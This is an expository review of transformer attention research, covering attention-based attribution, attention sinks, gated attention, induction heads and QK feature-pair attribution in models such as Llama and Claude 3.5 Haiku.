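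They tested AT2 on Llama 3.1 8B and Phi-3.5-mini, with tasks such as summarising news and answering questions from documents. They also tested it on a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, where they traced answers back to the model's own intermediate reasoning. AT2 consistently beat both average attention and a gradient baseline. It roughly matched a method that runs dozens of new ablations for every text, even on Phi-3.5-mini, where average attention performed very badly. It took less than half the time of a single forward pass. Coefficients learned from a general set of instructions worked about as well as those learned on the task itself.

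Averaging attention weights over all heads can hide a head that attends to the relevant words. In one example, Phi-3.5-mini was given a report of an American football game and generated a sentence saying that a kicker made field goals of 27, 21 and 25 yards. One head in layer 19 put high weights on those three numbers in the report, while heads in layers 6 and 25 attended to seemingly unrelated words. When the weights were averaged over all heads, an arbitrary token had the highest weight.

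Cohen-Wang and colleagues also used AT2's scores to improve a model's answers in a question-answering task where two passages contain the answer and most of the others are distractors. They discarded the passages that AT2 scored as less important and had the model answer again. The answers improved more than when they chose the passages by average attention or by 32 ablations. *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (2026) applies the same idea to a model that reasons about images. It uses the attention from each head to each image region to predict what would happen if the model could not attend to that region. In a model with 32 layers of 36 heads, that is 1,152 numbers per region.

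Attention weights can therefore show which parts of a text mattered, once ablations have established which heads' weights are reliable. Some of AT2's success may come from how it defines importance. Cohen-Wang and colleagues hid text by blocking attention to it, and attention weights are well suited to predicting the effect of doing so. The coefficients are also fitted statistically, so a head may receive a large one merely because its weights resemble those of another head that influences the output.

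## The first token that receives much of the attention

In most language models, the first token in the text gets the most attention, whatever that token is. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies, reports that in LLaMA and other widely used models the first token often receives the largest weight in 98% of heads. Researchers call such a token an attention sink. Sinks can also form on line breaks and punctuation, and in image models on patches of plain background.

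Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023) introduced the term "attention sink" in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, while trying to save memory. A model that is generating text stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens to avoid recomputing them, so the store grows as the text gets longer. Keeping only the most recent tokens saves memory but can make the model's predictions much worse. When Llama-2-13B processed a 65,000-token book with only the latest 1,024 tokens in store, its perplexity was 5,158. With the first four tokens and the latest 1,020 in store, it was 5.40.

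The opening words of a book can hardly matter that much to a sentence tens of thousands of tokens later. When Xiao and colleagues replaced the first four tokens with line breaks, perplexity was still only 5.60. In the smaller Llama-2-7B, they found that the last token of a 4,096-token text often gave more than half of its attention to the first token, in every layer except the bottom two.

Removing the sink does so much damage because softmax makes the weights sum to 1. If the first token has a weight of 0.9, the other weights sum to 0.1. Without the first token, they must sum to 1, so each becomes ten times as large, and the head adds a far bigger vector to the residual stream than it did in training.

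How common sinks are depends on the threshold used to count them. Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, counted a head as having a sink if its average weight on the first token was above 0.3. By that standard, 99% of heads in LLaMA3-8B had a sink, as did 77% in the older GPT2-XL. With random tokens instead of real text, the figure for LLaMA3-8B was still 91%. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, used a threshold of 0.8 and found 46% of heads above it in LLaMA 3.1 8B and 78% in the largest version, LLaMA 3.1 405B.

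Many models place a special start token before every text, and training determines whether the attention sink is tied to that token or to the first position. *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?* (2026) reports that moving the start token to position 8 in Llama and Mistral models moved the sink with it. A Qwen model, which does not add a start token by default, had its sink on whichever token came first.

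### Weight times value

A large weight on a very short value vector adds little to a head's output. For example, a weight of 0.9 on a value vector of length 0.1 adds a vector of length 0.09, while a weight of 0.1 on a value vector of length 2 adds one of length 0.2.

*Attention is Not Only a Weight* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2020) turned this into a method called norm-based analysis. The method multiplies the value by the attention weight, applies the output matrix W_O, and measures the length of the result, rather than using the weight alone. The paper applied it to BERT, a Google model from 2018 that reads text in both directions. Earlier work had found that many of BERT's heads attend heavily to a separator token that marks the end of a passage. Clark and colleagues had guessed in 2019 that attending to this token was a way for a head to do nothing.

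The measurements fit that guess. Separator tokens received very large weights but contributed little, because their vectors were short where their weights were high. The rank correlation between weight and vector length was −0.69 for separators, compared with −0.06 for ordinary words. Frequent words such as "the" also had shorter vectors in BERT, but a plot of the weights would not show this, because the weights hardly depended on frequency.

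Gu and colleagues found the same pattern in LLaMA3-8B, where the first token's values are much shorter than those of other tokens. According to *Contribution Weights* (2026), the sink's value also tends to point against the values of meaningful tokens, so it partly cancels what they add. If the two vectors in the example above pointed in exactly opposite directions, the head's output would have length 0.11 instead of 0.2. A sink can therefore reduce a head's output both by taking weight away from other tokens and by partly cancelling what they still add.

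### Nowhere else to put the weight

Xiao and colleagues attributed the attention sink to the requirement that softmax weights sum to one. A head that responds to a specific feature will often have no matching token, but it must still distribute all of its weight. Putting that weight on a token whose value vector is close to zero avoids adding noise. The first token works well for this because every later token can attend to it.

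Barbero and colleagues describe a head in the first layer of Gemma 7B that behaves this way. It attends sharply to the previous token when that token is an apostrophe, and otherwise attends to the start token. In their example, the apostrophe has the longest value vector and the start token the shortest, so the head makes a large change after an apostrophe and almost none otherwise.

Gu and colleagues tested the explanation by training small models, with about 60 million parameters, that differed only in their attention. In some, they gave each head an extra learned key that belonged to no token and was paired with a fixed value vector. In others, they replaced the exponential in softmax with a sigmoid, which turns each score into a number between 0 and 1, with or without dividing the results by their total.

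| Attention | Heads with a sink on the first token | Heads with a sink on the extra key | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 18.2% | – | 3.73 |
| Softmax, extra key with a value of zero | 0.0% | 73.3% | 3.72 |
| Softmax, extra key with a value of length 20 | 25.9% | 1.5% | 3.71 |
| Sigmoid, divided by the total | 30.2% | – | 3.74 |
| Sigmoid, not divided | 0.4% | – | 3.70 |

The heads used the extra key as their sink when its value was zero, and returned to the first token when its value was a long vector. The two sigmoid models differ only in whether the weights must sum to one, and only the model with that constraint developed sinks, which is strong evidence that the constraint is a cause. The result also held at a billion parameters, where dropping softmax reduced the share of heads with a sink from 45% to 2.5% and raised the loss slightly, from 3.07 to 3.10.

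### A task that softmax cannot do without a sink

These experiments show that training tends to produce sinks. Ran-Milo (2026), in *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers*, proved that softmax transformers need sinks to perform one simple task.

The input is a start token followed by random vectors, one of which is marked as the trigger. At the trigger, the model must output the average of the tokens after the start token, up to and including the trigger. Everywhere else it must output zero. For the sequence start, a, b, t, c, with t as the trigger, the correct outputs are 0, 0, 0, (a + b + t)/3 and 0. The task is an idealised version of what the apostrophe head does.

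The theorem concerns models with a single softmax attention layer. As such a model's worst-case error approaches zero, its attention weight on the start token must approach 1 at every position except the trigger. This holds for all inputs except a share that also approaches zero.

The proof assumes the opposite, that the model keeps giving some ordinary token z a fixed share of the weight, say 0.1, at a position where the output should be zero. Ran-Milo uses shorter sequences, where z has at least as much weight and there are fewer other tokens, to show that other tokens cannot cancel z's contribution. That contribution must therefore be almost zero, and so must the value of z. A token's value is the same for every query token, so z also adds almost nothing at the trigger, even though the output there should be an average that includes z.

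To complete the contradiction, Ran-Milo takes two such tokens, z and z′, which differ in one coordinate, and compares the sequences (start, z, t) and (start, z′, t). The correct outputs at the trigger differ by half of z − z′. In the model, the start token and z contribute almost nothing, so the output is almost entirely the trigger's own value times its weight. Swapping z for z′ can change that weight but not the direction of the value, so the model's two outputs can differ only along that direction. Each token has at least two random coordinates, so Ran-Milo can choose z and z′ to differ in another direction, and the model must get at least one of the sequences wrong.

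ReLU attention can do this task without a sink. It keeps positive scores, sets negative ones to zero, and in Ran-Milo's version divides by the number of tokens after the start token. The head can give each of those tokens a score of 1 when the query token is the trigger and 0 otherwise. In the sequence above, a, b and t then get weights of 1/3 each at the trigger, and every weight is zero at all other positions. Ran-Milo trained both kinds of model on sequences of 16 tokens. At positions other than the trigger, the softmax model put nearly all its weight on the start token, while the ReLU model put almost none there.

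For models with several layers the theorem is much weaker. It guarantees a near-total sink only in at least one layer and at one position. In a trained model with four layers of four heads, one head had no sink while others did. The proof also covers only attention layers, without the feed-forward layers that might remove an unwanted output. The theorem cannot explain why nearly every head in LLaMA3-8B has a sink, but it gives a reason to doubt remedies that only penalise attention to the first token. Ran-Milo expects a softmax model penalised this way either to lose its ability to switch heads off or to form a sink elsewhere, much as the sink in Gu and colleagues' models moved to the extra key.

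### Mixing, huge activations and shared information

Barbero and colleagues accept that sinks let heads do nothing, and ask why it would be useful for so many heads to do nothing. Over many layers and long texts, mixing information between tokens could make the vectors at different positions too similar to tell apart. Sinks slow this mixing. On this account, larger models and models trained on longer texts should have stronger sinks.

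There is good evidence that sinks are more common in models trained on longer pieces of text. Barbero and colleagues trained models of about 120 million parameters on the same number of tokens, cut into pieces of different lengths. Models trained on pieces of 128 tokens had essentially no sinks, while those trained on much longer pieces had many, with similar losses. The evidence that sinks are more common in larger models is weaker. The share of strong sinks rose with size in the three LLaMA 3.1 models, but Gu and colleagues, using a looser threshold, found such a trend in only one of the five model families they compared.

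Barbero and colleagues also replaced one word in a prompt to Gemma 7B, such as "greatest" with "best", and tracked how far the change spread. The replacement altered the vectors at other positions much more when they had removed the start token. That fits their account, but the effect may also arise because removing the token breaks the model. In small models that they trained with a start token always present, leaving it out raised the loss from 2.69 to 7.56.

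Other work explains how sinks form. From an early layer onwards, a few entries in the first token's residual-stream vector become huge. Researchers call these entries massive activations. Models rescale each vector before attention, and these few entries dominate the rescaled vector. The key computed from it is short, but it points in nearly the same direction as most queries, and Gu and colleagues found that this alignment is enough to give it the highest score. This also explains why no head in a LLaMA model has a sink when a text consists of one token repeated. Every position then has the same huge entries, so none stands out. Sinks can form without massive activations, though, as they did in the models with an extra zero-value key.

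Yoo, Jang and Chung (2026) pose a more serious challenge to the idea of an idle head in *On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs*. They removed single heads from Qwen2.5-Omni, a model that handles video, sound and text. Removing one head with an average sink weight of about 0.76 improved the model's score on a hallucination test by 1.4 points. Removing another, with a weight of 0.78, lowered the score by 3.9 points. A high sink weight is therefore a poor guide to which heads one can delete. One reason may be that some heads, like the apostrophe head, are idle on most tokens but important on a few.

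Yoo and colleagues propose a different reason. Nearly all tokens attend to the sink, so its value acts as a constant that the head adds at nearly every position, and they think later layers use this constant as a global signal. When they suppressed the sink by zeroing the largest entry of its key, accuracy on one video test fell from 54.1% to 48.6%. But suppressing the sink also forces the heads to spread their weight over other tokens, so accuracy should fall even if the sink's value carried nothing useful.

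Under a causal mask, the first token attends only to itself, so if it is always the same start token, its vector is the same for every text. That vector can supply a useful constant, but no information about the particular input. *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?* supports this with a test on three models, in which the most attended positions predicted a text's topic no better than chance. A sink later in the text, such as a full stop, can attend to earlier tokens and so could store a summary of what came before.

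*BOS Summary* (Zhu, Zare Zade and colleagues, 2026) let the start token attend to the whole prompt in a single layer. Without retraining, the average score of Qwen3-VL-8B on four tests with images rose from 77.3% to 78.6%, and the sink became weaker. Later layers can evidently use information placed in the start token, although an ordinary model cannot put it there.

### Gates

ReLU and sigmoid attention let a head give zero weight to every token. *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (Qiu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) keeps softmax and adds a gate, which multiplies each head's output by numbers between 0 and 1. The model computes these numbers from the query token's own vector. When they are close to 0, the head contributes little, whatever its attention weights are.

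Gates cut the average share of attention on the first token from 46.7% to 4.8%, and in one layer from 83% to 4%. In a model with 15 billion parameters, they lowered perplexity from 6.03 to 5.76. Using twice as many extra parameters to add feed-forward capacity lowered it only to 5.96. Qiu and colleagues attribute part of the gain to the extra non-linearity, so the improvement doesn't show that sinks were harmful. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) describes Kimi K3, a large model with 93 layers, as using gates in the 24 layers that attend to the full text.

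Gates make attention patterns look more informative, but a gated head may attend strongly to a meaningful word and still add little to the output because its gate is nearly closed. Interpreting the head's pattern therefore requires multiplying the attention weights by the gate as well as by the values.

### A jump at distance 100

Sinks can distort averages even in analyses that aren't about the first token. One such average is Dangal and Shakya's measurement of how attention declines with distance. They picked 30 random query tokens in each text and, for each distance, averaged the weight on the token that far back across all heads and layers.

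| Model | 5 tokens back | 80 back | 95 back | 100 back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.0184 | 0.0015 | 0.0017 | 0.0156 |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 0.0110 | 0.0011 | 0.0014 | 0.0403 |
| OPT-1.3B | 0.0113 | 0.0021 | 0.0022 | 0.0291 |

Attention declines with distance, as expected, but at exactly 100 tokens it jumps, in LLaMA to 29 times its value at 95. Dangal and Shakya recognised this as the attention sink, since some of the tokens they measured at that distance were the first in the text. Presumably they had drawn query tokens only from positions with at least 100 tokens before them, so no shorter distance could reach the start. Without this explanation, the jump would suggest that a word 100 tokens back matters more to the model than one five tokens back.

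If the first token gets an average weight of 0.6, only 6 or 7 in every 100 measurements need to fall on it to produce the jump. Dangal and Shakya left out the distance where the jump occurred, but it was easy to spot only because it was confined to one point. If they had drawn query tokens from anywhere in the text, the sink would have raised the average at every distance, and the curve would have looked smooth.

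The sink also lowers all the other weights. In a text of 200 tokens, equal attention would give each token 0.005. If the first token receives 0.7, the rest average 0.0015, which is about what the table shows at 80 tokens. Low values like these may reflect a strong sink as much as a failure to attend to distant tokens.

Deleting the first token from the pattern and rescaling the remaining weights to sum to one can make the pattern more misleading. Suppose one head gives 0.98 to the first token and 0.01 to each of two words, while another gives those two words 0.5 each. After rescaling, the two patterns are identical, although the first head is almost inactive. It is safer to leave the remaining weights as they are and multiply each by the length of its value vector, as Kobayashi and colleagues did.

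## Induction heads: completing a repeated name

When the current token has appeared earlier in the text, an induction head attends to whatever came after it last time and makes the model more likely to write that again. In "Aunt Sally smiled. Aunt", the head at the second "Aunt" attends to "Sally". Researchers write this rule as A B … A → B. When the current token is new to the text, the head attends to the first token, the attention sink, and adds very little. The name "induction head" comes from inductive reasoning, in which B having followed A once suggests that it may do so again.

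Elhage and colleagues found these heads in small models with two attention layers and no feed-forward layers. The rule works for any A and B. When they gave a model the same string of random tokens three times, the heads still attended to the right places, even though the model could not rely on knowing which words usually go together.

### How two heads produce the match

At the second "Aunt", the head has to give "Sally" a high score, but the word "Sally" doesn't resemble "Aunt". In the first layer, a head computes the key for "Sally" from that word alone, so apart from position the key is the same after "Aunt" as after "Mrs". A model with one attention layer therefore can't follow the rule. With two layers, an earlier head can add the information that "Sally" came after "Aunt".

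An example input is a start token followed by "Aunt", "Sally", "smiled" and "Aunt". In the first layer, a previous-token head attends from each token to the one before it. At "Sally", it adds a vector to the residual stream that marks "Sally" as preceded by "Aunt". At "smiled", it adds one that marks "smiled" as preceded by "Sally".

In the second layer, the induction head computes its query from the second "Aunt" and its keys largely from these marks. The key at "Sally" matches the query, so "Sally" gets most of the weight, and the OV circuit copies "Sally" to the final position. If the model then writes "Sally", the same process at that token leads to "smiled". This way, the head can help repeat a long passage token by token.

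In symbols, let x_A and x_S be the starting vectors of "Aunt" and "Sally", and let P be the OV circuit of the previous-token head. If that head puts all its weight on the previous token, the vector at "Sally" becomes x_S + P x_A. With W for the later head's W_Qᵀ W_K, and leaving out what the first head wrote at the second "Aunt", the score is

s = x_Aᵀ W (x_S + P x_A) / √d = [ x_Aᵀ W x_S + x_Aᵀ (W P) x_A ] / √d

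The first term compares "Aunt" with "Sally" and matters little in an induction head. The second term compares the current token with the token before the key token. This term is large if the matrix W P gives large values when the same token is on both sides.

Suppose W P produces a score of 5 for identical tokens and 0 for different ones, and the start token always scores 3. At "smiled", nothing matches, so the start token gets a weight of 0.87. At the second "Aunt", "Sally" gets 0.87 and the start token drops to 0.12.

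Elhage and colleagues checked this account against the weights of a trained model. A matrix that maps most vectors to something pointing the same way has mainly positive eigenvalues. If the account is right, this should be true of both the matrix used for matching (W P) and the one used for copying (the OV circuit). All the induction heads in their two-layer model were close to the positive extreme for both matrices.

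### Composition

When a later head uses the output of an earlier one, researchers say that the two heads compose. The earlier head's output can feed into the later head's keys (K-composition, as in the induction head above), its queries (Q-composition) or its values (V-composition). V-composition produces the virtual attention heads described earlier, which move information in two steps. Q- and K-composition change where the later head attends, and no single head could reproduce the result.

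GPT-2 adds position vectors to the residual stream, which makes a second mechanism for induction possible. An earlier head attends from the second "Aunt" to the first and copies its position. The induction head then uses Q-composition to shift that position forward by one and attends there. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, reported evidence that GPT-2 does this. Both mechanisms would highlight "Sally" in a plot of the induction head's weights, so we cannot tell from the plot which one the model uses.

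The two heads can also be many layers apart. *Perplexity Ranks Activation Quantisers but Understates What They Remove* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers stored Qwen3-4B's activations at low precision, which weakened its ability to complete repeated sequences, and then restored single connections between heads. The model recovered some of that ability when they restored the output of one head in layer 2 only where it enters the queries and keys of certain heads in layers 22 to 24. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes induction in larger models as more complex than in two-layer models, but the same in principle.

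### The 2022 case for induction heads

In-context learning is a language model's ability to pick up a pattern or a task from its prompt without any change to its weights. Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads might account for most of this ability, even in large models.

"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" defines an induction head by two behaviours on repeated random tokens. The head attends to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token (prefix matching), and its output raises the probability of the token it attends to (copying). The definition leaves out the mechanism because the paper had no method for working it out from the weights of a model with feed-forward layers.

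"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" (Olsson et al., 2022) measures in-context learning in 34 models by comparing each model's loss on the 50th token of a text with its loss on the 500th. A model that uses context well should do better on the later token. In models with more than one layer, this gap grew abruptly early in training, after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, and induction heads formed in the same window. The gap rose from less than 0.15 nats to about 0.4, so the correct token typically gets about 1.5 times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50. Models with only one layer didn't develop induction heads, and their gap stayed small.

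The change in predictions also looked like induction. In the opening of the first Harry Potter book, models became much better at completing repeats of "Dursleys". They became worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before.

Olsson and colleagues ran two kinds of experiment to test whether induction heads cause in-context learning. In the first, they let each head mix a token's key with the key of the token before it, so that a single layer could do what normally takes two. One-layer models then developed in-context learning, and deeper models developed it earlier than usual. In the second, they removed heads one at a time from small models. In the models without feed-forward layers, almost all the in-context learning came from induction heads.

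They had no such ablations for their large models, and they pointed out a possible confound. Induction heads may form when a model first learns to compose heads at all, in which case other useful combinations of heads could appear at the same time.

Their most suggestive evidence from a large model was that some induction heads did more than copy. In a model with 13 billion parameters, one head that passed the random-token test also attended from a sentence to the corresponding words of its translation. Another processed lists in which each line paired a month or colour with an animal or fruit, then gave a number for the type of pair. It put about 65% of its attention on earlier lines of the correct type.

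In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) studied how induction heads form in a simplified transformer trained on a minimal task. They found that the training time needed for an induction head to form grows with the square of the text's length, so doubling the length would roughly quadruple the time.

### Writing a score as a sum of feature pairs

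The methods used on the two-layer models do not carry over directly to a model like Claude 3.5 Haiku, where each vector has passed through many layers before a head reads it. Kamath and colleagues gave Haiku the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", and the model completed it with "Sally". Their earlier method, which held attention patterns fixed, showed a strong link from the first "Sally" to the answer but did not explain why the model had attended to that word.

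QK attribution fills this gap by breaking down the attention score. A sparse autoencoder first approximates the residual-stream vector at each token as a sum of features, a constant bias b, and an error e for whatever the features miss:

query token: x_q = Σₘ fₘ uₘ + b + e_q

key token: x_k = Σₙ gₙ uₙ + b + e_k

Each u is a feature's direction, and f and g are the strengths with which the features are active at the two tokens. Substituting both sums into the score and multiplying out gives

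s = [ Σₘ Σₙ fₘ gₙ (uₘᵀ W uₙ) + Σₘ fₘ (uₘᵀ W b) + Σₙ gₙ (bᵀ W uₙ) + bᵀ W b + terms containing e_q or e_k ] / √d

The double sum has one term for each pair of a query feature and a key feature, and the terms add up exactly to the attention score. With 50 active features on each side there would be 2,500 pairs, so Kamath and colleagues sort the terms by size and examine the largest. If the model normalises its vectors before attention, they first replace the normalisation with a linear approximation.

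Each feature pair contributes the product of its activations, fₘ and gₙ, and the factor uₘᵀ W uₙ. The activations depend on the text, but the factor depends only on the head's weights and the two feature directions, as *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) also explains. We can therefore compute which pairs a head could respond to without running the model on any text, but not which pairs will occur.

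Before reading a head's scores, one has to know which heads matter. For a link between a feature s at one token and a feature t at a later token, one layer up, each head has a head loading:

loading = f_s f_t (u_tᵀ W_O W_V u_s) × the head's attention weight between the two tokens

A head has a high loading if it attends strongly and its OV circuit turns the first feature into the second. Kamath and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on every layer so that only one attention layer lies between the two features. Otherwise, they would have had to trace a huge number of paths through several heads. However, this approach makes links through feed-forward layers nonlinear, so the analysis may hold only for the prompt being studied.

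### What made Haiku attend to "Sally"

A small set of heads carried "Sally" to the final "Aunt". Two kinds of interaction accounted for much of their scores. One raised the score of any name, and the other raised the score of an aunt's or uncle's name. These interactions are less strict than the rule in the two-layer models, where the score depends on whether two tokens are identical.

The previous-token step was also present. Most links from the first "Aunt" to "Sally" turned an "Aunt" feature into a "last token was Aunt" feature, and largely the same heads carried these links. The heads' scores came mainly from "first name" features at "Sally" interacting with features at "Aunt" that respond to titles before a name, such as "Mr." These heads appear to attend to the previous token partly because of its content. The method cannot measure how much position also matters, so it may overstate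 the role of content.

To test this, Kamath and colleagues scaled down the "name of aunt or uncle" features at "Sally", but only where the chosen heads compute their attention scores. The heads could still copy "Sally" if they attended to it. After this change, Haiku stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted common names for aunts instead. This is strong evidence that the features caused the copying on this prompt. It also shows that the model still used the word "Aunt" when it could no longer retrieve the name.

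Kamath and colleagues had to steer roughly 3–10% of the model's heads to get this result, so the copying depended on more than one or two heads. They suspect that when one head stops attending to "Sally", others in later layers start doing so. Consistent with that explanation, they needed to steer fewer than half as many heads when they froze the attention patterns of all the others. They warn that the steered heads probably have other functions on other text.

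### Several reasons inside one score

A single attention score can combine separate reasons for attending to a token, as a variant of the prompt shows. In this variant, the aunt is called Mary Sue and the text stops after the second "Aunt Mary", which Haiku completes with "Sue". Kamath and colleagues found two strong interactions between the final "Mary" and the earlier "Sue", while the cross terms were weak.

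| Feature at the final "Mary" | Key feature: token after "Mary" | Key feature: name of aunt or uncle |
|---|---|---|
| "Mary" | strong | weak |
| Name of aunt or uncle | weak | strong |

The head must make at least two independent comparisons and add the results to produce this table. If each score were one number for the query times one number for the key, the two diagonal entries could both be strong only if at least one of the other entries was too. In linear algebra terms, the table has rank at least 2.

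"Sue" scores well on both comparisons. In a longer text, the "Poppins" in "Mary Poppins" would score well only on the first, and the name of another aunt only on the second. Kamath and colleagues call this account a great simplification. For example, the query's bias term also interacted with general name features, so these heads tend to attend to names whatever the query token is.

### Heads that match a rhyme

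Kamath and colleagues started from single prompts. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool for studying a head over a broad range of text. A user picks a head from a chart that ranks all heads by measures such as layer or induction score. The tool displays texts on which the head attends most strongly, and computes the feature interactions behind any chosen pair of tokens. It does this for the QK circuit and for the OV circuit, where it pairs features at the attended token with features that the head writes.

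A head's induction score, measured on ordinary text, is its average attention weight on the token that followed an earlier copy of the current token. In Haiku, heads with high scores in early layers mostly copied literally. Those in middle layers often did something looser, which researchers call fuzzy induction. The score can miss such heads because it counts only identical tokens.

In one example, a head attended from "gleam", a word that had not appeared before, to the line break after "dream". The strongest interaction was between a feature for an "ea" sound at the end of a line and one for a line break after an "ee" sound. This is still A B … A → B, but A is a sound and B is a line break. The QK circuit matched the words by sound, and the OV circuit copied the line break literally, turning "current token is a line break" into "write a line break".

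Luger and colleagues also found heads that match words with their translations, antonyms with each other, "aunt" with "uncle", and the first item of one list with the first item of another. Attention weights alone would be hard to interpret in such cases. A link between "gleam" and a line break looks like noise to someone expecting the tokens to be related in meaning.

Composition can make a link look even stranger. In a text about a trip to Zambia, one head attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to the "a" in "we've had a real laugh". This was partly because an earlier head had attended from "a" to "chikumbuso", the name of a Zambian charity, and written Zambia features at "a", which the later head's keys then read.

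Other fuzzy heads copy something more abstract than a token. Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, distinguished token induction heads, which copy the next token, from concept induction heads, which copy whole words. They tested heads on words that a model splits into several tokens, such as "waxwing" (w, ax, wing), by inserting a head's output from a prompt with a repeated passage into one without the repetition. If this raised the probability of the second token, "ax", before the model had written the first, the head was probably carrying the whole word. Concept induction heads tended to attend to the end of a word, where models often store its meaning.

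Removing Llama-2-7B's main concept heads made it worse at translating words and at giving synonyms and antonyms, but it could still copy text. Removing its main token heads left it unable to copy nonsense, but it could still copy English words, which either kind of head can handle. With 32 token heads removed, it paraphrased a sentence that it would otherwise have repeated exactly. Llama-3-8B, treated the same way, turned a Python loop into a one-line expression with the same meaning when copying it. The separation between the two kinds of head was less clear in Pythia-6.9B, an older open model.

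### What the attribution leaves out

QK attribution does not account for the competition between tokens in softmax. Suppose a text mentions both Aunt Sally and Uncle Bob before the final "Aunt", and the "name of aunt or uncle" interaction adds 4 to each name's score. That interaction would come first in a ranked list of contributions to the score for "Sally". But it doesn't affect how attention is split between the two names, because the equal contributions cancel in softmax. A smaller term may determine which name gets more attention.

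Luger and colleagues give the related example of a head that could follow the rule "attend to A if it is present, otherwise to B" just by scoring A higher than B. Their tool analyzes one pair of tokens at a time, so it would not reveal such a rule.

Kamath and colleagues also left position out of their analysis of "Aunt Sally". If several people with titles had appeared in the text, the head would probably need to favour the most recent one, and feature interactions alone would not show how it did so. Error terms are also a problem because they are part of the score but have no readable label. In another case, errors hid the inputs from other tokens, and the researchers could not trace the mechanism further.

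ACC++, a method from a Boston University group that includes Tassis and Crovella (2026), looks for small sets of directions in the query and key vectors that cause a head to attend to a particular token. It needs only one run of the model and no trained dictionary of features. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* describes a different approach, in which a team at Fudan University trained a replacement for the attention layers of Qwen3-1.7B, built from many simpler units. The replacement learns its own QK circuits, so researchers still have to check that it attends for the same reasons as the original heads.

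### How much induction heads contribute

Induction heads are clearly important for tasks that consist mainly of copying. In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), removing all of them reduced two models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to chance on artificial sequences. A 3-billion-parameter model did much worse but stayed above chance. Removing the same number of other heads had little effect.

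Feed-forward layers also help complete a repeated name. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) compared the effects of removing the strongest induction head and removing the feed-forward layer next to it in eight small open models. The feed-forward layer mattered about as much as the head, or more. In the smallest Pythia model, removing the head lowered a copying score by 1.41, compared with 2.16 for the feed-forward layer.

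The larger claim, that induction heads explain most in-context learning, has held up less well. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compares induction heads with function-vector heads in 12 models with up to 7 billion parameters. When a prompt lists examples such as "hot → cold, tall → short", the output of a function-vector head represents the task, here "give the opposite". Adding that output to the model's activations on a prompt with no useful examples can make the model perform the task.

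Induction heads and function-vector heads are easy to confuse. In seven of the models, no head was in the top 2% for both, but function-vector heads typically had higher induction scores than 90–95% of all heads. Removing the heads with the highest induction scores would therefore remove some function-vector heads too. Yin and Steinhardt corrected for this by sparing the top 2% of one kind whenever they removed the other.

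They then tested the models on 19 tasks with ten examples each. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads reduced accuracy only about as much as removing random heads, while removing function-vector heads reduced it substantially. Olsson and colleagues had instead measured the difference in loss between early and late tokens. On that measure, removing induction heads had the larger effect in all but the smallest models, although the gap shrank as models grew. Much of the apparent conflict between the two studies therefore arises because they measured different things and called both in-context learning.

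Yin and Steinhardt suspect that induction heads may still help a model develop function-vector heads. In the Pythia models, induction heads appeared after about 1,000 of 143,000 training steps, and function-vector heads after about 16,000. Many function-vector heads started with high induction scores that later fell, and no heads changed from function-vector to induction. Another possibility they consider is that these heads still perform induction alongside other behaviours, which lowers their induction scores. *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) describes heads that continue abstract patterns rather than specific tokens, and finds that their outputs can serve as function vectors, so the boundary between induction heads and function-vector heads may not be sharp.

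In *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison with three 36-layer models based on a 3-billion-parameter design. The first was an ordinary transformer, the second was grown from four layers by repeatedly duplicating blocks of layers during training, and the third ran one block of layers twice. In all three, function-vector heads mattered more for learning a task from examples, and induction heads mattered more for the difference between early and late tokens.

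They also removed 9% of the heads and measured the damage at each position in texts of 4,096 tokens. The damage from removing function-vector heads soon levelled off, while the damage from removing induction heads kept growing. Late in the text, induction heads became more important than function-vector heads in the grown and looped models, but not in the ordinary one. In the grown model, ten of the twelve strongest induction heads descended from two heads in the original four layers.

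## Heads that select an answer or detect a mismatch

Induction heads match the current token, or a property of it such as its sound, with earlier text. Some other heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku behave more as if they applied a logical condition. One attends to the correct option in a multiple-choice question. One group of heads attends from "yellow" to "banana" because bananas are yellow, and another group attends from "red" to "banana" because bananas are not red. Another head attends from a country's name to the one city in a list that is not in that country.

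Researchers inferred these rules from a few prompts, or from sentences they wrote for the purpose, so the rules may not hold on other text. A head that seems to check whether an answer is right may instead be reading the result of a check the model computed earlier.

### An option marked as correct

The multiple-choice prompt given to Haiku contained the question "In what year did World War II end?", the options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865, and then "Answer: (". Haiku completed it with "B". An earlier analysis, which held attention patterns fixed, had linked the "B" in the prompt directly to the "B" in the answer, but it did not show why the model attended to that option.

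Kamath and colleagues used QK attribution to examine the fairly small group of heads that carried this link. A "correct answer" feature at option B interacted with a feature at the final position for being about to answer a multiple-choice question. It also interacted with the query's bias term, which is the same on every text. These heads therefore generally tend to attend to correct answers, and do so more strongly when a multiple-choice answer is due.

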